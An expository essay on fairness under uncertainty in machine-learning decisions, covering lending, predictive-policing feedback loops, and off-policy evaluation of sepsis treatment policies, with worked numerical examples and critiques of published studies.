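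If the true rate is 60% in both cases, a sample of 400 borrowers passes the test about 98% of the time and a sample of 25 passes about 15% of the time. People who would repay therefore have very different chances of an offer, which violates equal opportunity. A refusal also adds no repayment record that could narrow the interval.

The lower-bound rule does prevent some bad loans. If a lender has data on 25 borrowers comparable to an applicant, and the true repayment rate for that group is 45%, the plain estimate would lead the lender to wrongly accept such applicants about 31% of the time. Under the lower-bound rule, this would happen less than 1% of the time. Those loans would hurt applicants as well as the lender, because a default damages the borrower's prospects.

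How much pessimism harms a small group depends on what the learner is comparing. If it ranks people for a scarce good, such as places in a treatment programme, it puts people with few comparable records below others with the same expected benefit. If it chooses between treatments for one patient, having few records may not change its choice. With 25 records on each of two treatments and estimated cure rates of 60% and 75%, the lower ends of the uncertainty ranges are 41% and 58%, so the learner picks the same treatment as it would without the penalty for uncertainty.

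Pessimism can change the choice when one option has much more evidence behind it. Suppose that for patients like this one, the standard treatment has an estimated cure rate of 60% from 400 records and a newer one has 70% from 25. The lower ends of the confidence intervals are 55% and 52%, so a pessimistic learner picks the standard treatment and gives up an estimated gain of 10 points, some of which may be luck. The lender's cut-off works similarly, because only a refusal has a certain return.

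This harm to small groups is inferred from how the penalty works, and direct tests on under-represented groups appear to be missing from the research. The closest evidence comes from *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which trained conservative Q-learning on mixtures of expert and random records for two simulated robots. Performance fell as the expert share shrank. This shows that the method can lose good behaviour when it is rare in the data, but a small share of expert records is not the same as a small group of people.

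### What ensembles measure

Another way to set the penalty is to train several models and see how far they disagree. Such a collection is an ensemble. For M models with predictions f₁ to f_M, the usual measures are

average: μ = (1/M) Σ f_m

disagreement: u = (1/M) Σ (f_m − μ)²

A deep ensemble is a set of neural networks trained on the same records that differ only in random details, such as their starting weights and the order in which they see the data. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, argue that their disagreement therefore reflects only the randomness of training. It doesn't measure how much the answer would change with a different sample of records, or any error that all the networks share.

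One study used artificial data, which can be sampled without limit, to measure how much predictions really vary across datasets and training runs. It trained 200 networks, ten on each of 20 fresh datasets. A ten-member ensemble trained on one dataset showed less variation than these 200 networks did. In a region where the true curve was hard to learn, all the ensemble's members made a similar mistake, so its estimate of epistemic uncertainty was low and the error was counted as noise in the data. Training each member on a different resample of the records captures some of the missing variation, but in the experiments this method also underestimated the total.

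*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) is more favourable to deep ensembles. It also reports that they capture the uncertainty that comes from random training, but finds that this part appears to be the largest, which would explain why ensembles often work well. The two papers differ mainly on how much uncertainty ensembles miss, which may vary from problem to problem.

*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) divides a language model's avoidable error into a visible part, which averaging an ensemble of models removes, and an invisible part, which remains. Both parts shrink as models get larger, but the invisible part shrinks faster, so ensembles detect a growing share of the avoidable error. In one family of models, the fitted curves imply that making the models ten times larger reduces the visible part by about 31% and the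 invisible part by about 42%. Ensembles detect less when their members share most of their training and separate only near the end, which is a common way to save compute.

An offline learner that takes its penalty from an ensemble may therefore subtract too little. Kumar and colleagues found that even the lowest value from an ensemble of Q-functions tended to overestimate returns. Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating any estimate of epistemic uncertainty as a minimum.

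Bias in the records is harder to detect, because it affects every model trained on them. (Jiménez and colleagues use "bias" to mean systematic error in the model, which can occur even with accurate records.) In the hospital example, the missed follow-up visits would cut group B's recorded cure rate under treatment 2 from 70% to about 23%. Models trained on those records would all give the lower figure, and resampling the records would reproduce it. With 10,000 such patients, the standard error would be 0.4 percentage points, so a pessimistic learner would subtract almost nothing from an estimate that was 47 points too low. Jin and colleagues' guarantee would not help, because it assumes that the recorded rewards are the ones the policy is meant to earn.

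## What happens when past decisions determine which outcomes are recorded?

A lender's records show repayment only for approved loans, a problem known as selective labels. If the lender approves someone who then defaults, the default enters the records and lowers the estimated chance that similar applicants will repay. But if it refuses someone who would have repaid, no outcome is recorded, so the estimate that led to the refusal doesn't change.

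Suppose a lender makes ten trial loans to people without a bank account and continues only while at least half of them are repaid. If the true repayment rate is 60%, there is a 17% chance that fewer than five of the ten borrowers repay. The lender then stops and never finds out that it was unlucky. If the true rate is 40%, there is a 37% chance that five or more repay and the lender continues, but another hundred loans will very probably bring the observed repayment rate below half.

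Approved loans can also give a misleading picture of the people refused. Suppose 100 applicants have identical files, and loan officers approve the 40 who make a good impression at interview. If 36 of those repay, the recorded repayment rate is 90%. If 36 of the 60 refused applicants would also have repaid, the true rate for applicants with such files is 72%. The usual check, testing the model on held-back records, does not reveal the error. *ML-fairness-gym* (Srinivasan, 2020) points out that a test set drawn from past loans also leaves out the refused applicants.

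### Two police districts

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to decide where officers go next. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studies what happens when officers add to those records only in the places they visit. Its model has one officer and two districts, A and B. Each day the officer picks a district at random, with probability equal to that district's share of recorded crime. The officer finds a crime with probability λ_A in district A and λ_B in district B, and each crime found adds one record to that district's count. This process is called a Pólya urn, after a game in which a ball is drawn at random and put back with another of the same colour.

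If the districts have n_A and n_B records, the chance that the next record comes from A is

n_A λ_A / (n_A λ_A + n_B λ_B)

Suppose A starts with 6 records and B with 4, and their true crime rates are equal. Because the rates are equal, the next record comes from A with probability 0.6, which makes A's share of the records 7/11, or from B with probability 0.4, which makes A's share 6/11. A's expected share is therefore 0.6 × 7/11 + 0.4 × 6/11 = 0.6. The same holds after every later record, so A's expected share stays at 60% even though crime is evenly split.

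In each run, the share drifts before settling at a value drawn from a beta distribution whose parameters are the two starting counts. With 6 and 4 records, the standard deviation of the final share is about 15 percentage points, and roughly one run in four ends with most patrols in B. With 600 and 400, the standard deviation is 1.5 points, so nearly every run ends close to the original 60/40 split.

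If the true crime rates differ, the starting counts don't affect the long-run result. Suppose A's rate is 10%, B's is 11%, and A currently has 60% of the records. The next record comes from A with probability 57.7%, so A's share tends to fall. Ensign and colleagues prove that B eventually gets all the patrols, although it has only 52% of the crime.

That result describes the limit, and convergence can be extremely slow. If A starts with 600 records and B with 400, I estimate that B would catch up with A only when the total reached about 69,000 records, and no police force would ever make enough records for B to reach 90%. If B's rate were double A's, B would catch up at about 1,800 records and reach 90% at about 81,000. Convergence is faster if old records expire, as they do in Ensign and colleagues' simulations, where each record has a 1% chance of disappearing each day.

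Their correction discards some of the records before the software uses them. It keeps each record from one district with a probability equal to the other district's share of patrols. When A gets 60% of patrols and B gets 40%, the chance that a given day adds a record is 0.6 × 0.10 × 0.4 = 0.024 for A and 0.4 × 0.11 × 0.6 = 0.0264 for B. The ratio between these chances is 10 to 11 at any split, so the shares settle at the true ones. However, a district with 90% of the patrols loses nine records in ten. Weighting each record in inverse proportion to the patrol rate follows the same logic and keeps all the records.

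Residents report crimes in both districts wherever the officer goes. These reports weaken the feedback loop but don't remove it. If reported and discovered crimes count equally and B's crime rate is double A's, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives B 73% of patrols, although B has 67% of the crime.

They also simulated two Oakland districts using data Kristian Lum and William Isaac assembled for a 2016 study. The districts started with 609 and 379 recorded incidents, and estimates of drug use implied that the first should get 56.7% of patrols. When only discovered incidents counted, the urn model eventually sent officers only to the first district. A version of PredPol, a commercial policing system, gave widely varying results over 300 simulated years. With the correction, its predictions fluctuated around the right figure. Because the starting records were real but the later crimes were simulated,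 the results are evidence about the software, not about what Oakland's police did.

The correction assumes that officers find crime in proportion to its true rate and that patrols do not change that rate. Suppose the true rates are equal, but officers are twice as likely to record the same conduct in A. A's corrected share would still settle at 67%, because the correction adjusts for where officers go but not for differences in what they record. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that the correction may fail when recorded crime does not track true crime.

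### Counting the applicants a lender refused

Lee and colleagues (2026) list selective labels as one of six kinds of uncertainty.

| Kind of uncertainty | What a lender would ask |
|---|---|
| Desired state | Which existing inequalities should we try to correct? |
| Representation | How far do our records differ from the population? |
| Measurement | Do the recorded features capture what we want to know? |
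| Model | Would another model predict better? |
| Prediction | How wide is the range around this applicant's estimate? |
| Feedback | Would the people we refused have repaid? |

The first four kinds of uncertainty affect the whole system, while prediction and feedback uncertainty vary between people and groups. The kinds also increase one another. For example, refusing loans to members of a group leaves few repayment records for that group, which widens the range around each member's estimate and can lead to more refusals. Auditors can use the list as a checklist. Lee and colleagues' experiments deal with the last three kinds.

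They argue that a lender should count the results of refusals as well as approvals. Let d be 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal, let y be 1 if the applicant would repay, and let g and l be the gain from a repaid loan and the loss from a default. Their utility is

u = d[yg − (1 − y)l] + (1 − d)[(1 − y)g − yl]

The first bracket is ordinary profit. The second adds g when the lender refuses someone who would default and subtracts l when it refuses someone who would repay. In ordinary accounting, refusing a defaulter saves l and refusing a repayer forgoes g. With g = 40 and l = 100, a profit-maximising lender needs a repayment chance above 71%, but under this utility approval is better whenever the chance exceeds 50%, whatever g and l are.

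Lee and colleagues tested several lending methods on synthetic applicants, because only in a simulation can anyone know whether a refused applicant would have repaid. The lender sees every outcome in the first quarter. For the next nine quarters it sees outcomes only for approved loans and updates a logistic regression, a standard model for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. They compared five methods:

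- The naive method has no exploration.
- Naive exploration also lends to a random few applicants from an "uncertain region" between clear approval and clear refusal.
- Weighted exploration favours applicants in that region with a higher estimated chance of repaying.
- Uncertainty-aware exploration samples only applicants whose 95% confidence interval includes the approval threshold.
- The counterfactual method has no exploration and adds a term for refused applicants to the training objective.

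In the main experiments, the first four methods performed similarly. When the simulated bias came from past inequality or from how repayments were recorded, the counterfactual method produced much smaller gaps between groups, measured against true repayment, without lowering cumulative profit. With no bias, it earned slightly less than the others.

A wider sweep of settings in the appendix is less favourable. There the counterfactual method was consistently the least profitable, and weighted exploration ranked first on profit in nearly every condition. The counterfactual method still did well on fairness when the bias affected repayment labels, but it ranked worst when the model used a distorted stand-in for salary. Weighted and uncertainty-aware exploration also gave smaller and less variable gaps in approval rates than the naive method. (The sweep's settings list eight rounds instead of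 ten. The appendix's equations also apply the simulated bias to the group that the main text calls the advantaged majority, which makes the direction of the gaps hard to interpret.)

The counterfactual method's training formula raises a further doubt, because its term for refused applicants is not the one in the utility. It is

(1 − D)[pg − (1 − p)l]

where D is a smoothed version of the decision, near 1 for approval and near 0 for refusal, and p is the model's own estimate of the chance of repayment. With the same g and l, refusing someone with a 90% chance now adds 0.9 × 40 − 0.1 × 100 = 26 to the objective. Under the utility, the same refusal would cost 86 on average. Approving that person also adds 26 on average if the estimate is right, so the formula gives no reason to prefer approval.

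The formula rewards a higher p for people the lender refuses. Raising p by 10 percentage points adds 14 to the objective, and there are no repayment records to check the increase against. If the code follows the printed formula, the method's success may come partly from this built-in optimism about refused applicants. That would help a group whose repayments the records understate, but it would not help identify which refused applicants would repay.

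Changing the sign would not supply the missing information either. In the example of the 100 identical files, a model fitted to the approved loans would predict a 90% repayment rate for the refused applicants, but only 60% of them would repay. Lending to some of them would reveal the difference. This is the argument for exploration, though the people who receive those loans bear some of the risk.

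### When a loan changes the borrower

In the urn model, patrols change the records but leave the crime rates alone. A loan can also change the person who receives it. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, asked what common fairness rules do to a group's average credit score after one round of lending. In their simulation, a repaid loan raises the borrower's score by 75 points and a default lowers it by 150. A borrower with repayment chance p therefore expects a change of

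75p − 150(1 − p)

which is positive when p is above two thirds. If a default costs the lender four times what a repaid loan earns, the lender makes money only when p is above 80%. A profit-maximising lender is then more cautious than borrowers' own interests require, so its loans raise the average score, though by less than they could.

Equal lending rates can do harm. For example, suppose 90% of applicants belong to a larger group and 10% to a smaller one, and each repaid loan earns the lender 1 unit.

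| Chance of repaying | Larger group, per 100 people | Smaller group, per 100 people | Lender's average profit per loan | Average score change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 10 | +0.5 | +52.5 |
| 70% | 20 | 20 | −0.5 | +7.5 |
| 40% | 20 | 70 | −2.0 | −60 |

With no fairness rule, the lender approves only applicants in the top row. The smaller group gets 10 loans per 100 people, and its average score rises by about 5 points. If the lender must lend to both groups at the same rate, it could cut the larger group's rate, but each percentage point cut there loses 0.5 × 90% = 0.45, while each point added in the smaller group costs at most 2 × 10% = 0.20. It therefore raises the smaller group's rate to 60%. The new borrowers include 30 people with a 40% chance of repaying, and the group's average score falls by about 11 points in the same round that the lender meets the equal-rates rule.

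Equal opportunity, which requires equal approval rates among people who would repay, does slightly worse in this example. The lender makes about 63 loans per 100 people in the smaller group, and the average score falls by 13 points. Liu and colleagues show that either rule can do better, depending on how scores are distributed.

They also applied the model to 301,536 US credit scores from 2003. When a default cost the lender four times what a repaid loan earned, equal lending rates lowered the average score of Black borrowers, while equal opportunity and plain profit maximisation both raised it by similar amounts. When a default cost ten times as much, neither fairness rule lowered the average. A more cautious lender turns down more people who would benefit from a loan, so a rule that makes it lend more is less likely to push lending so far that the average score falls. The same applies if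 the lender's scores understate a group's ability to repay, so measurement bias in that direction strengthens the case for a fairness rule.

Liu and colleagues suggest the more direct objective of raising the disadvantaged group's average score as far as possible while limiting the lender's loss of profit. In the example, the lender would approve the top two rows, and the smaller group's average would rise by nearly 7 points. This requires a good model of how loans affect borrowers, and the 75 and 150 in the example are assumptions. Liu and colleagues' main model also assumes that a refusal doesn't affect the applicant's score. In Wen and colleagues' model, a refusal can make later repayment less likely, which would weaken the case for cautious lending.

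### Many rounds of lending

In 2020, Alexander D'Amour, Srinivasan and colleagues extended Liu and colleagues' lending problem to many rounds. Srinivasan reports that a lender can give groups equal opportunity in every round and still fail to give it overall. Suppose that in each of two groups, the lender approves 50% of the applicants who would repay in year one, and 90% of such applicants in year two. If the first group has 80 of these applicants in year one and 20 in year two, the lender approves 40 + 18 = 58 of the 100. If the second group has 20 and then 80, the lender approves 10 + 72 = 82 of the 100.

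Dankloff observes in *Long term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics* that most work on long-term fairness models how decisions change applicants' qualifications. Decisions can also change who applies. In *Simulating Eutopia*, Palit, Das and colleagues (2026) built a lending simulator in which approvals encourage a group to apply again and wealthier groups apply more. The simulator has 12,000 men and 12,000 women, with starting wealth based on census income data, and the men start richer. The table gives averages over ten runs for a learner that accounts for how people respond to its policy.

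| What the lender maximises | Profit (millions) | Final wealth gap | Men's wealth growth ÷ women's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit alone | 7.50 | 1,181 | 4.67 |
| Profit, with a penalty for unequal opportunity | 7.44 | 1,087 | 3.98 |
| Profit, with a penalty for unequal wealth | 4.91 | 47 | 1.05 |

The equal-opportunity penalty did little because the lender met that requirement early. The penalty's weight then shrank towards its minimum, and the lender went back to maximising profit. Men applied about four times as often as women and received about four times as many loans per person. The share of women receiving a loan in each period peaked at 5–7% and then fell to 1.8%. Approval rates still looked equal because the test covers only people who apply. A penalty on the wealth gap stays active because the gap keeps reopening.

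Palit and colleagues recommend measuring outcomes for this reason, but their other results show that the choice of outcome is not enough on its own. Maximising the poorer group's wealth left a wealth gap of 3,082, larger than when maximising profit alone. An ordinary learner, which ignored how people respond, overcorrected when given the wealth-gap penalty, and women's wealth grew about five times as fast as men's. The simulator also favours generous lending because borrowers who default lose no wealth, whereas in Liu and colleagues' model, defaults make excessive lending harmful.

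Differences like this explain why simulations disagree about fairness rules. Palit and colleagues report that D'Amour and colleagues found long-run harm to the disadvantaged group from an equal-opportunity lender but not from a profit-maximising one. In Palit and colleagues' own simulator, both lenders caused such harm. *Dynamic Modeling and Equilibria in Fair Decision Making* (2019) finds that profit-maximising lenders can widen gaps between groups, and that rules enforcing equal treatment close those gaps under its assumptions about how loans affect a population. *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (2025) finds that a very small advantage from network ties is enough to make a gap permanent. Even without that advantage, chance repeatedly opens temporary gaps, so a single test showing parity would be weak evidence of lasting parity. *FairSense* (2025), a tool for simulating lending,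 policing and opioid-risk scoring, takes its assumptions from earlier studies, and its developers warn that its results are only as good as those assumptions.

Later methods try to depend less on a correct simulator. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) sets limits on the later effects themselves, such as a change in a borrower's finances, and uses measurements of what followed decisions under an earlier model. Yin, Raab and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Fairness with Unknown Dynamics*, treat the problem as reinforcement learning in which the learner has to discover how the population responds. It maximises total reward over a fixed number of steps while keeping total unfairness within a limit:

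maximise V_r(π) subject to V_g(π) ≥ c

Here V_r is the expected total reward, V_g is an expected total that rises as the gap between groups narrows, and c is the required minimum. The learner can accept lower rewards now to reach a fairer and more productive population later. Yin and colleagues prove that the total shortfalls in reward and in fairness over K episodes grow no faster than √K, apart from logarithmic factors. The bound on the average shortfall per episode is therefore about ten times smaller after 10,000 episodes than after 100. The proof assumes that the learner observes the state of the whole population and that rewards and transitions follow a linear form. The experiments use simulated populations.

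Because this system learns by making real decisions, people in the early episodes bear most of its errors. Knowing the dynamics in advance may not protect them. *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems* (2023) computes lending policies that bring two groups to nearly equal loan and repayment rates in the long run. In its simulations, which start from real credit-score distributions, the groups' rates differ widely for the first 20 steps.

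## Can tests on past medical records show that a treatment policy works for every group?

Researchers usually train and test a treatment policy on the records of patients whom doctors treated using their own judgment. Off-policy evaluation uses records of care given under an older policy to estimate how a new one would perform. These tests can rule out some bad policies and identify promising ones. They are much weaker evidence that a policy works for every group, because few patients in the smaller groups happened to receive the care that the policy recommends.

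### Two ways to estimate a policy's results

Importance weighting gives more weight to patients whose doctors did what the new policy would have done. Suppose doctors gave a drug to 20 of 100 similar patients, 14 of those 20 recovered, and the new policy would give the drug to all 100. Each treated patient gets a weight of 1/0.2 = 5 and each untreated patient gets 0. The estimated recovery rate under the new policy is 14 × 5/100 = 70%.

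With several decisions, a patient's weight is a product with one factor for each decision:

w = π(a₁)/b(a₁) × π(a₂)/b(a₂) × …

Here π(a) is the probability that the new policy takes the recorded action in the patient's state at that point, and b(a) is the probability that the doctors took it in that state. The estimate is the average of w × G, where G is the patient's return. If the policy recommends only one action in each state, a single disagreement with the doctors sets the patient's weight w to zero.

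A common variant, weighted importance sampling, divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients. This adds some bias but prevents estimates outside the possible range. When Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) tried both versions on sepsis records in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, the plain version gave values many orders of magnitude outside that range.

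Fitted Q-evaluation repeats an update much like the one in Q-learning:

Q(s, a) ← r + γ Q(s′, π(s′))

Here, the update uses the action the new policy would take in s′ instead of the action with the highest estimate. The policy's estimated value is the average of Q over patients' first states. This method uses every record, so its results vary less. But the network has to extrapolate where doctors rarely took the policy's action, with the same risk of overestimation as in training.

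Comparing a policy's estimated value with the deaths in the records is a useful check. Gottesman and colleagues set the reward at +100 for survival and −100 for death, discounted over an average stay of 13 four-hour steps. The doctors' care had a value of about 30 at the actual death rate of 21%, and would have had a value of about 50 if nobody had died. The estimate for the learned policy, based on a fitted model of how patients' conditions change, was 70, which is higher than the value with no deaths.

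A recent steroid-dosing study also fails this check. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, used fitted Q-evaluation on 372 patients from outside the training data. They estimated a value of 1.82 for their policy and 1.71 for the clinicians, with non-overlapping confidence intervals. The reward was 1 for survival and −1 for death, and 32% of these patients died, so the clinicians' average reward from survival and death alone would be about 0.35. Bonuses for daily improvement could add at most 0.15 a day for seven days, for a maximum total of about 1.4. Unless the study rescaled its rewards or averaged over something other than patients' first days, 1.71 is higher than the clinicians' actual care could have scored.

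### How many patients the estimate rests on

Importance weighting has its own warning sign, the effective sample size:

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

Ten patients with equal weights have an effective sample size of 10. If nine have a weight of 1 and the tenth has a weight of 11, the effective sample size falls to 20²/130, or about 3, because the tenth patient has more than half of the total weight.

In Gottesman and colleagues' sepsis data, the test set had 3,855 patients, but on average only 25 had a weight above zero under the learned policy. They used this count as the effective sample size, and the formula above never gives a larger number. Even under a policy that always chose the doctors' most common action in each state, only 167 patients had a weight above zero.

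The 25 remaining patients were also unusual. They stayed for an average of 3.7 four-hour steps, compared with 13 for all patients, because a shorter stay involves fewer treatment decisions that could differ from the policy's. Under one estimator, a policy of never giving fluids or blood-pressure drugs scored best. That estimator counted only patients who had received neither, and they were less ill to begin with. Weighting could correct for this only if the records included some very ill patients who had gone untreated.

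A group that makes up 10% of patients would have two or three of the 25. If doctors follow the policy equally often in every group, all groups lose the same proportion of their patients, and the smallest group runs out of patients first. A small group loses patients faster if its usual care differs more from the policy, which is plausible when the policy learned mostly from the majority. Suppose doctors agree with the policy on 90% of decisions for 1,000 majority patients and 80% for 100 minority patients. After 13 decisions, about 254 majority patients and only 5 or 6 minority patients still match, so the ratio of majority to minority patients rises from 10 to about 46.

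Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019), in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, conclude that past records are most reliable for refining existing practice, not for discovering new treatments. This is sound advice for getting a trustworthy estimate, but it means researchers can best test the policies that change existing care least, even where that care is unequal.

### Confounding

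Some of the factors doctors consider when choosing a treatment also affect whether the patient survives. Suppose a hospital has 100 mildly ill and 100 severely ill patients, and doctors give a drug to 20 of the mild cases and 80 of the severe ones. Without the drug, 10% of mild cases and 50% of severe cases die. The drug cuts these rates to 8% and 40%. About 34 of the 100 treated patients die, compared with 18 of the 100 untreated ones, so the drug appears harmful even though it lowers the death rate in both groups.

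Comparing patients of equal severity removes the error. Importance weighting and fitted Q-evaluation both do this for factors in the patient's recorded state, but neither can adjust for unrecorded factors.

Confounding could also create a false difference between groups. If a hospital recorded severity carefully for group A but not for group B, the same analysis would make the drug look helpful in A and harmful in B. This risk is inferred from how confounding works, and it is unclear how often it occurs.

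The records may also contain too little variation in treatment to show its effects. Park, Sivaraman and Perer (2024), in *How Consistent Are Clinicians?*, trained models on data from 33,779 patients to predict changes in the severity of sepsis. The models predicted almost as well without the doctors' treatment decisions as with them. The doses doctors chose for similar patients may have differed too little to change the outcome measurably, though Park and colleagues add that their models may have failed to use the treatment information.

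### The AI Clinician and its critics

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) introduced the best-known policy of this kind in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They divided intensive-care stays into four-hour steps and sorted patients' measurements into 750 states. They then estimated how patients moved between states after each of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses, and chose the combination with the best expected survival in each state. As evidence, they reported that the policy's estimated value was reliably higher than the clinicians' and that, in a separate set of hospitals, deaths were lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the policy.

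Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, found that a policy of giving no drugs at all also outscored the clinicians in most runs. They built their own version of the AI Clinician, and for one patient it recommended no treatment through hours of dangerously low blood pressure. They blamed importance weighting, which counts deaths despite standard treatment against the clinicians but hardly counts them against a policy that would have treated those patients differently.

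Gottesman and colleagues (2018) saw learned policies recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so minimal treatment looked better even though there was almost no data on it for these patients.

In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), Komorowski and colleagues replied that they had excluded rare actions. In 513 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time. They also objected that one patient's chart from Jeter and colleagues' model was no evidence about their own, because Jeter and colleagues had used a different model and only patients who received both drugs. They argued that the no-drug policy scored well because its estimate rested on the healthiest patients, whereas the AI Clinician recommended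 more vasopressor than doctors gave. They agreed that the system was nowhere near ready for clinical use.

The reply weakens the argument that the AI Clinician itself neglects very ill patients, but it does not make the evaluation reliable. Records in the study averaged about 14 steps. Even if doctors had a 50% chance of agreeing with the policy at each step, far above 5%, only about one record in 16,000 would match it throughout.

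Finding that fewer patients died when their doses matched a policy's recommendations is also weak evidence that the policy works. Gottesman and colleagues plotted deaths against the gap between actual and recommended doses for their own learned policy, and deaths were lowest where the gap was zero. But they got the same U-shaped curve for a policy of random doses and a policy of no treatment. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, so almost any policy that recommends small doses will seem to match the doses that survivors received.

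The recommendations themselves can be unstable. When Gottesman and colleagues re-sorted patients into 100 states from different random starting points, the new policies agreed with the first on only 26% of treatment choices. In *Is deep reinforcement learning ready for practical applications in healthcare?*, Lu, Shahn and colleagues (2020) likewise found that the choice of inputs, time step, reward or random seed could significantly change a sepsis policy.

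Off-policy evaluation also assumes that doctors would follow the policy exactly. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) showed 24 intensive-care clinicians the AI Clinician's advice. The clinicians often adopted one part of a recommendation and rejected or delayed another. The records cannot show how patients would fare when doctors follow the policy only in part.

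### When time bins rearrange cause and effect

Most of these studies group irregularly timed medical records into equal time bins. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) tested how this affects a policy and the estimate of its value.

Suppose a nurse measures high blood sugar at 2:10 and raises the insulin dose at 2:24. Researchers often divide records into time bins and pair each bin's actions with measurements from the bin before, to avoid using information from after a decision. With four-hour bins starting at midnight, the insulin change appears to respond to readings taken before midnight, and the high reading appears to follow the insulin. In the records of 12,238 intensive-care patients, Frost and colleagues found this reversal in more than 70% of the cases where a dose change followed an abnormal reading.

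They then ran a simulated trial with 30 virtual patients with type 1 diabetes, using a simulator that US regulators accept in place of animal studies. A competent but imperfect policy generated the training records, making decisions at random intervals of ten minutes to two hours. Three offline methods, including conservative Q-learning and behavioural cloning, learned from the original records and from binned copies. Every policy that learned from four-hour bins did worse than the policy that generated the data, and returns were up to 60% lower than after training on the original timings.

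Fitted Q-evaluation did not reveal the failure. On the binned data, it predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times as high as those the policies achieved in the simulator. Its predictions were fairly accurate on the original records, so the binning was at least partly at fault. The effect may differ in size in real hospitals, because the simulator tracks only a few measurements and its decision times did not depend on how ill the patient was. The test group also had only two adults, two adolescents and two children, which is too few to measure differences between groups.

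Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 studies of offline reinforcement learning in healthcare from 2016 to 2026. Three tested their policies in a prospective human trial, two used a simulator, and the other 45 relied on past records alone. In 43 of the 50, the researchers resampled their data into regular intervals.

### A vasopressin rule and the groups it covered

In one of the largest recent studies, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS), Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) examined when doctors should add vasopressin for patients with septic shock who already receive norepinephrine, the usual first drug for raising blood pressure. They trained a policy on 3,608 patients from five California hospitals, then tested it on another 628 patients from those hospitals and 10,217 patients from 227 hospitals elsewhere in the United States.

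Each hour, the policy decides whether to start vasopressin. In the outside hospitals, it would have given the drug to 87% of patients, whereas doctors gave it to 31%. It would also have started the drug earlier, a median of 4 hours after the onset of shock compared with 5, and while patients were on a lower dose of norepinephrine. The policy's average reward, estimated by weighted importance sampling, was 31 points higher than the doctors' (95% interval 15 to 52).

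The researchers also compared deaths when care matched the rule and when it did not, adjusting for recorded differences between patients. An odds ratio below 1 means the adjusted odds of death were lower when care matched the rule.

| Analysis | Odds ratio for death in hospital | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Main result, all outside hospitals | 0.81 | 0.73 to 0.91 |
| Pittsburgh hospitals only, with hospital and ward details added | 0.87 | 0.75 to 1.01 |
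| Discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.79 to 1.11 |
| Two-hour steps instead of one-hour steps | not significant | |
| Equal weight for each part of the reward | not significant | |

The last four results show that the rule's apparent benefit depends on choices that doctors would not consider medical, though they do not show that the rule fails. One such choice is the reward, which combines survival with blood pressure, organ function, lactate and the norepinephrine dose. Vasopressin reduces the need for norepinephrine, so starting it can raise the reward even if it saves no lives. However, the rule also scored higher on the survival part alone.

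Unrecorded differences between patients could explain the main result too. Kalimouttou and colleagues calculated how strong such a difference would have to be, using a measure called the E-value. For a common outcome such as death in septic shock, the formula is

E = R + √(R(R − 1)), with R = 1/√(odds ratio)

An odds ratio of 0.81 gives R = 1.11 and E = 1.46. An unrecorded factor that changed both the chance of receiving matching care and the risk of death by 46% could account for the whole benefit. The upper end of the interval, 0.91, gives E = 1.27, so a weaker factor would be enough to make the result non-significant. The data did not include the source of the infection or how quickly doctors dealt with it. The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a critical appraisal of the study, adds that earlier randomised trials of vasopressin in sepsis found no significant reduction in deaths.

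Kalimouttou and colleagues found no significant difference by sex, race or age in what the rule recommended or how it performed. The rule recommends the drug for 87% of patients, so similar recommendations across groups are unsurprising, and they don't show that the groups benefit similarly. The lack of a significant difference in performance is informative only if the study had enough patients to detect a difference that matters.

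The California test set did not show that the treatment rule works for every group. It had 628 patients, 65 of them Black. The interval for the overall difference in reward between the rule and the doctors ran from −48 to 129, which is too wide to tell which did better. If the width depends only on the number of patients, an interval for the Black patients alone would be about three times as wide.

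The outside hospitals had 1,064 Black and 7,468 White patients. On the same assumption, an odds ratio of 0.81 among the Black patients would have an interval of roughly 0.58 to 1.14. If the rule actually lowered the odds of death for White patients (odds ratio 0.81) but raised them for Black patients (odds ratio 1.10), a standard test would find no significant difference between the groups about six times in ten. It would detect the same contrast between men and women about three times in four, because each sex has thousands of patients. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a benefit for White patients and none for Black patients, the study would need about 24,000 Black patients with the same number of White patients.

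Some groups have no separate result because the study placed Asian, Hispanic and Native American patients in one category with people of unknown race. That category made up 45% of the training data.

### Estimated benefits for Medicaid patients

In *Reinforcement Learning to Prevent Acute Care Events Among Medicaid Populations*, Basu, Muralidharan and colleagues (2025) present the most direct claim that a policy learned from health records makes care fairer. The study used data on 3,175 members of Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes, in Virginia and Washington. At each step, their care teams could offer one of nine kinds of help, such as housing assistance, mental health support or watchful waiting. The learning method, SARSA, updates its estimates using the action the care team actually took next.

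Basu and colleagues report that the policy reduced the share of patients with an emergency visit or hospital stay from 58% to 46%. They also report that a measure of unequal results fell from 5.3% to 3.8% between men and women, and from 8.9% to 5.6% across racial and ethnic groups.

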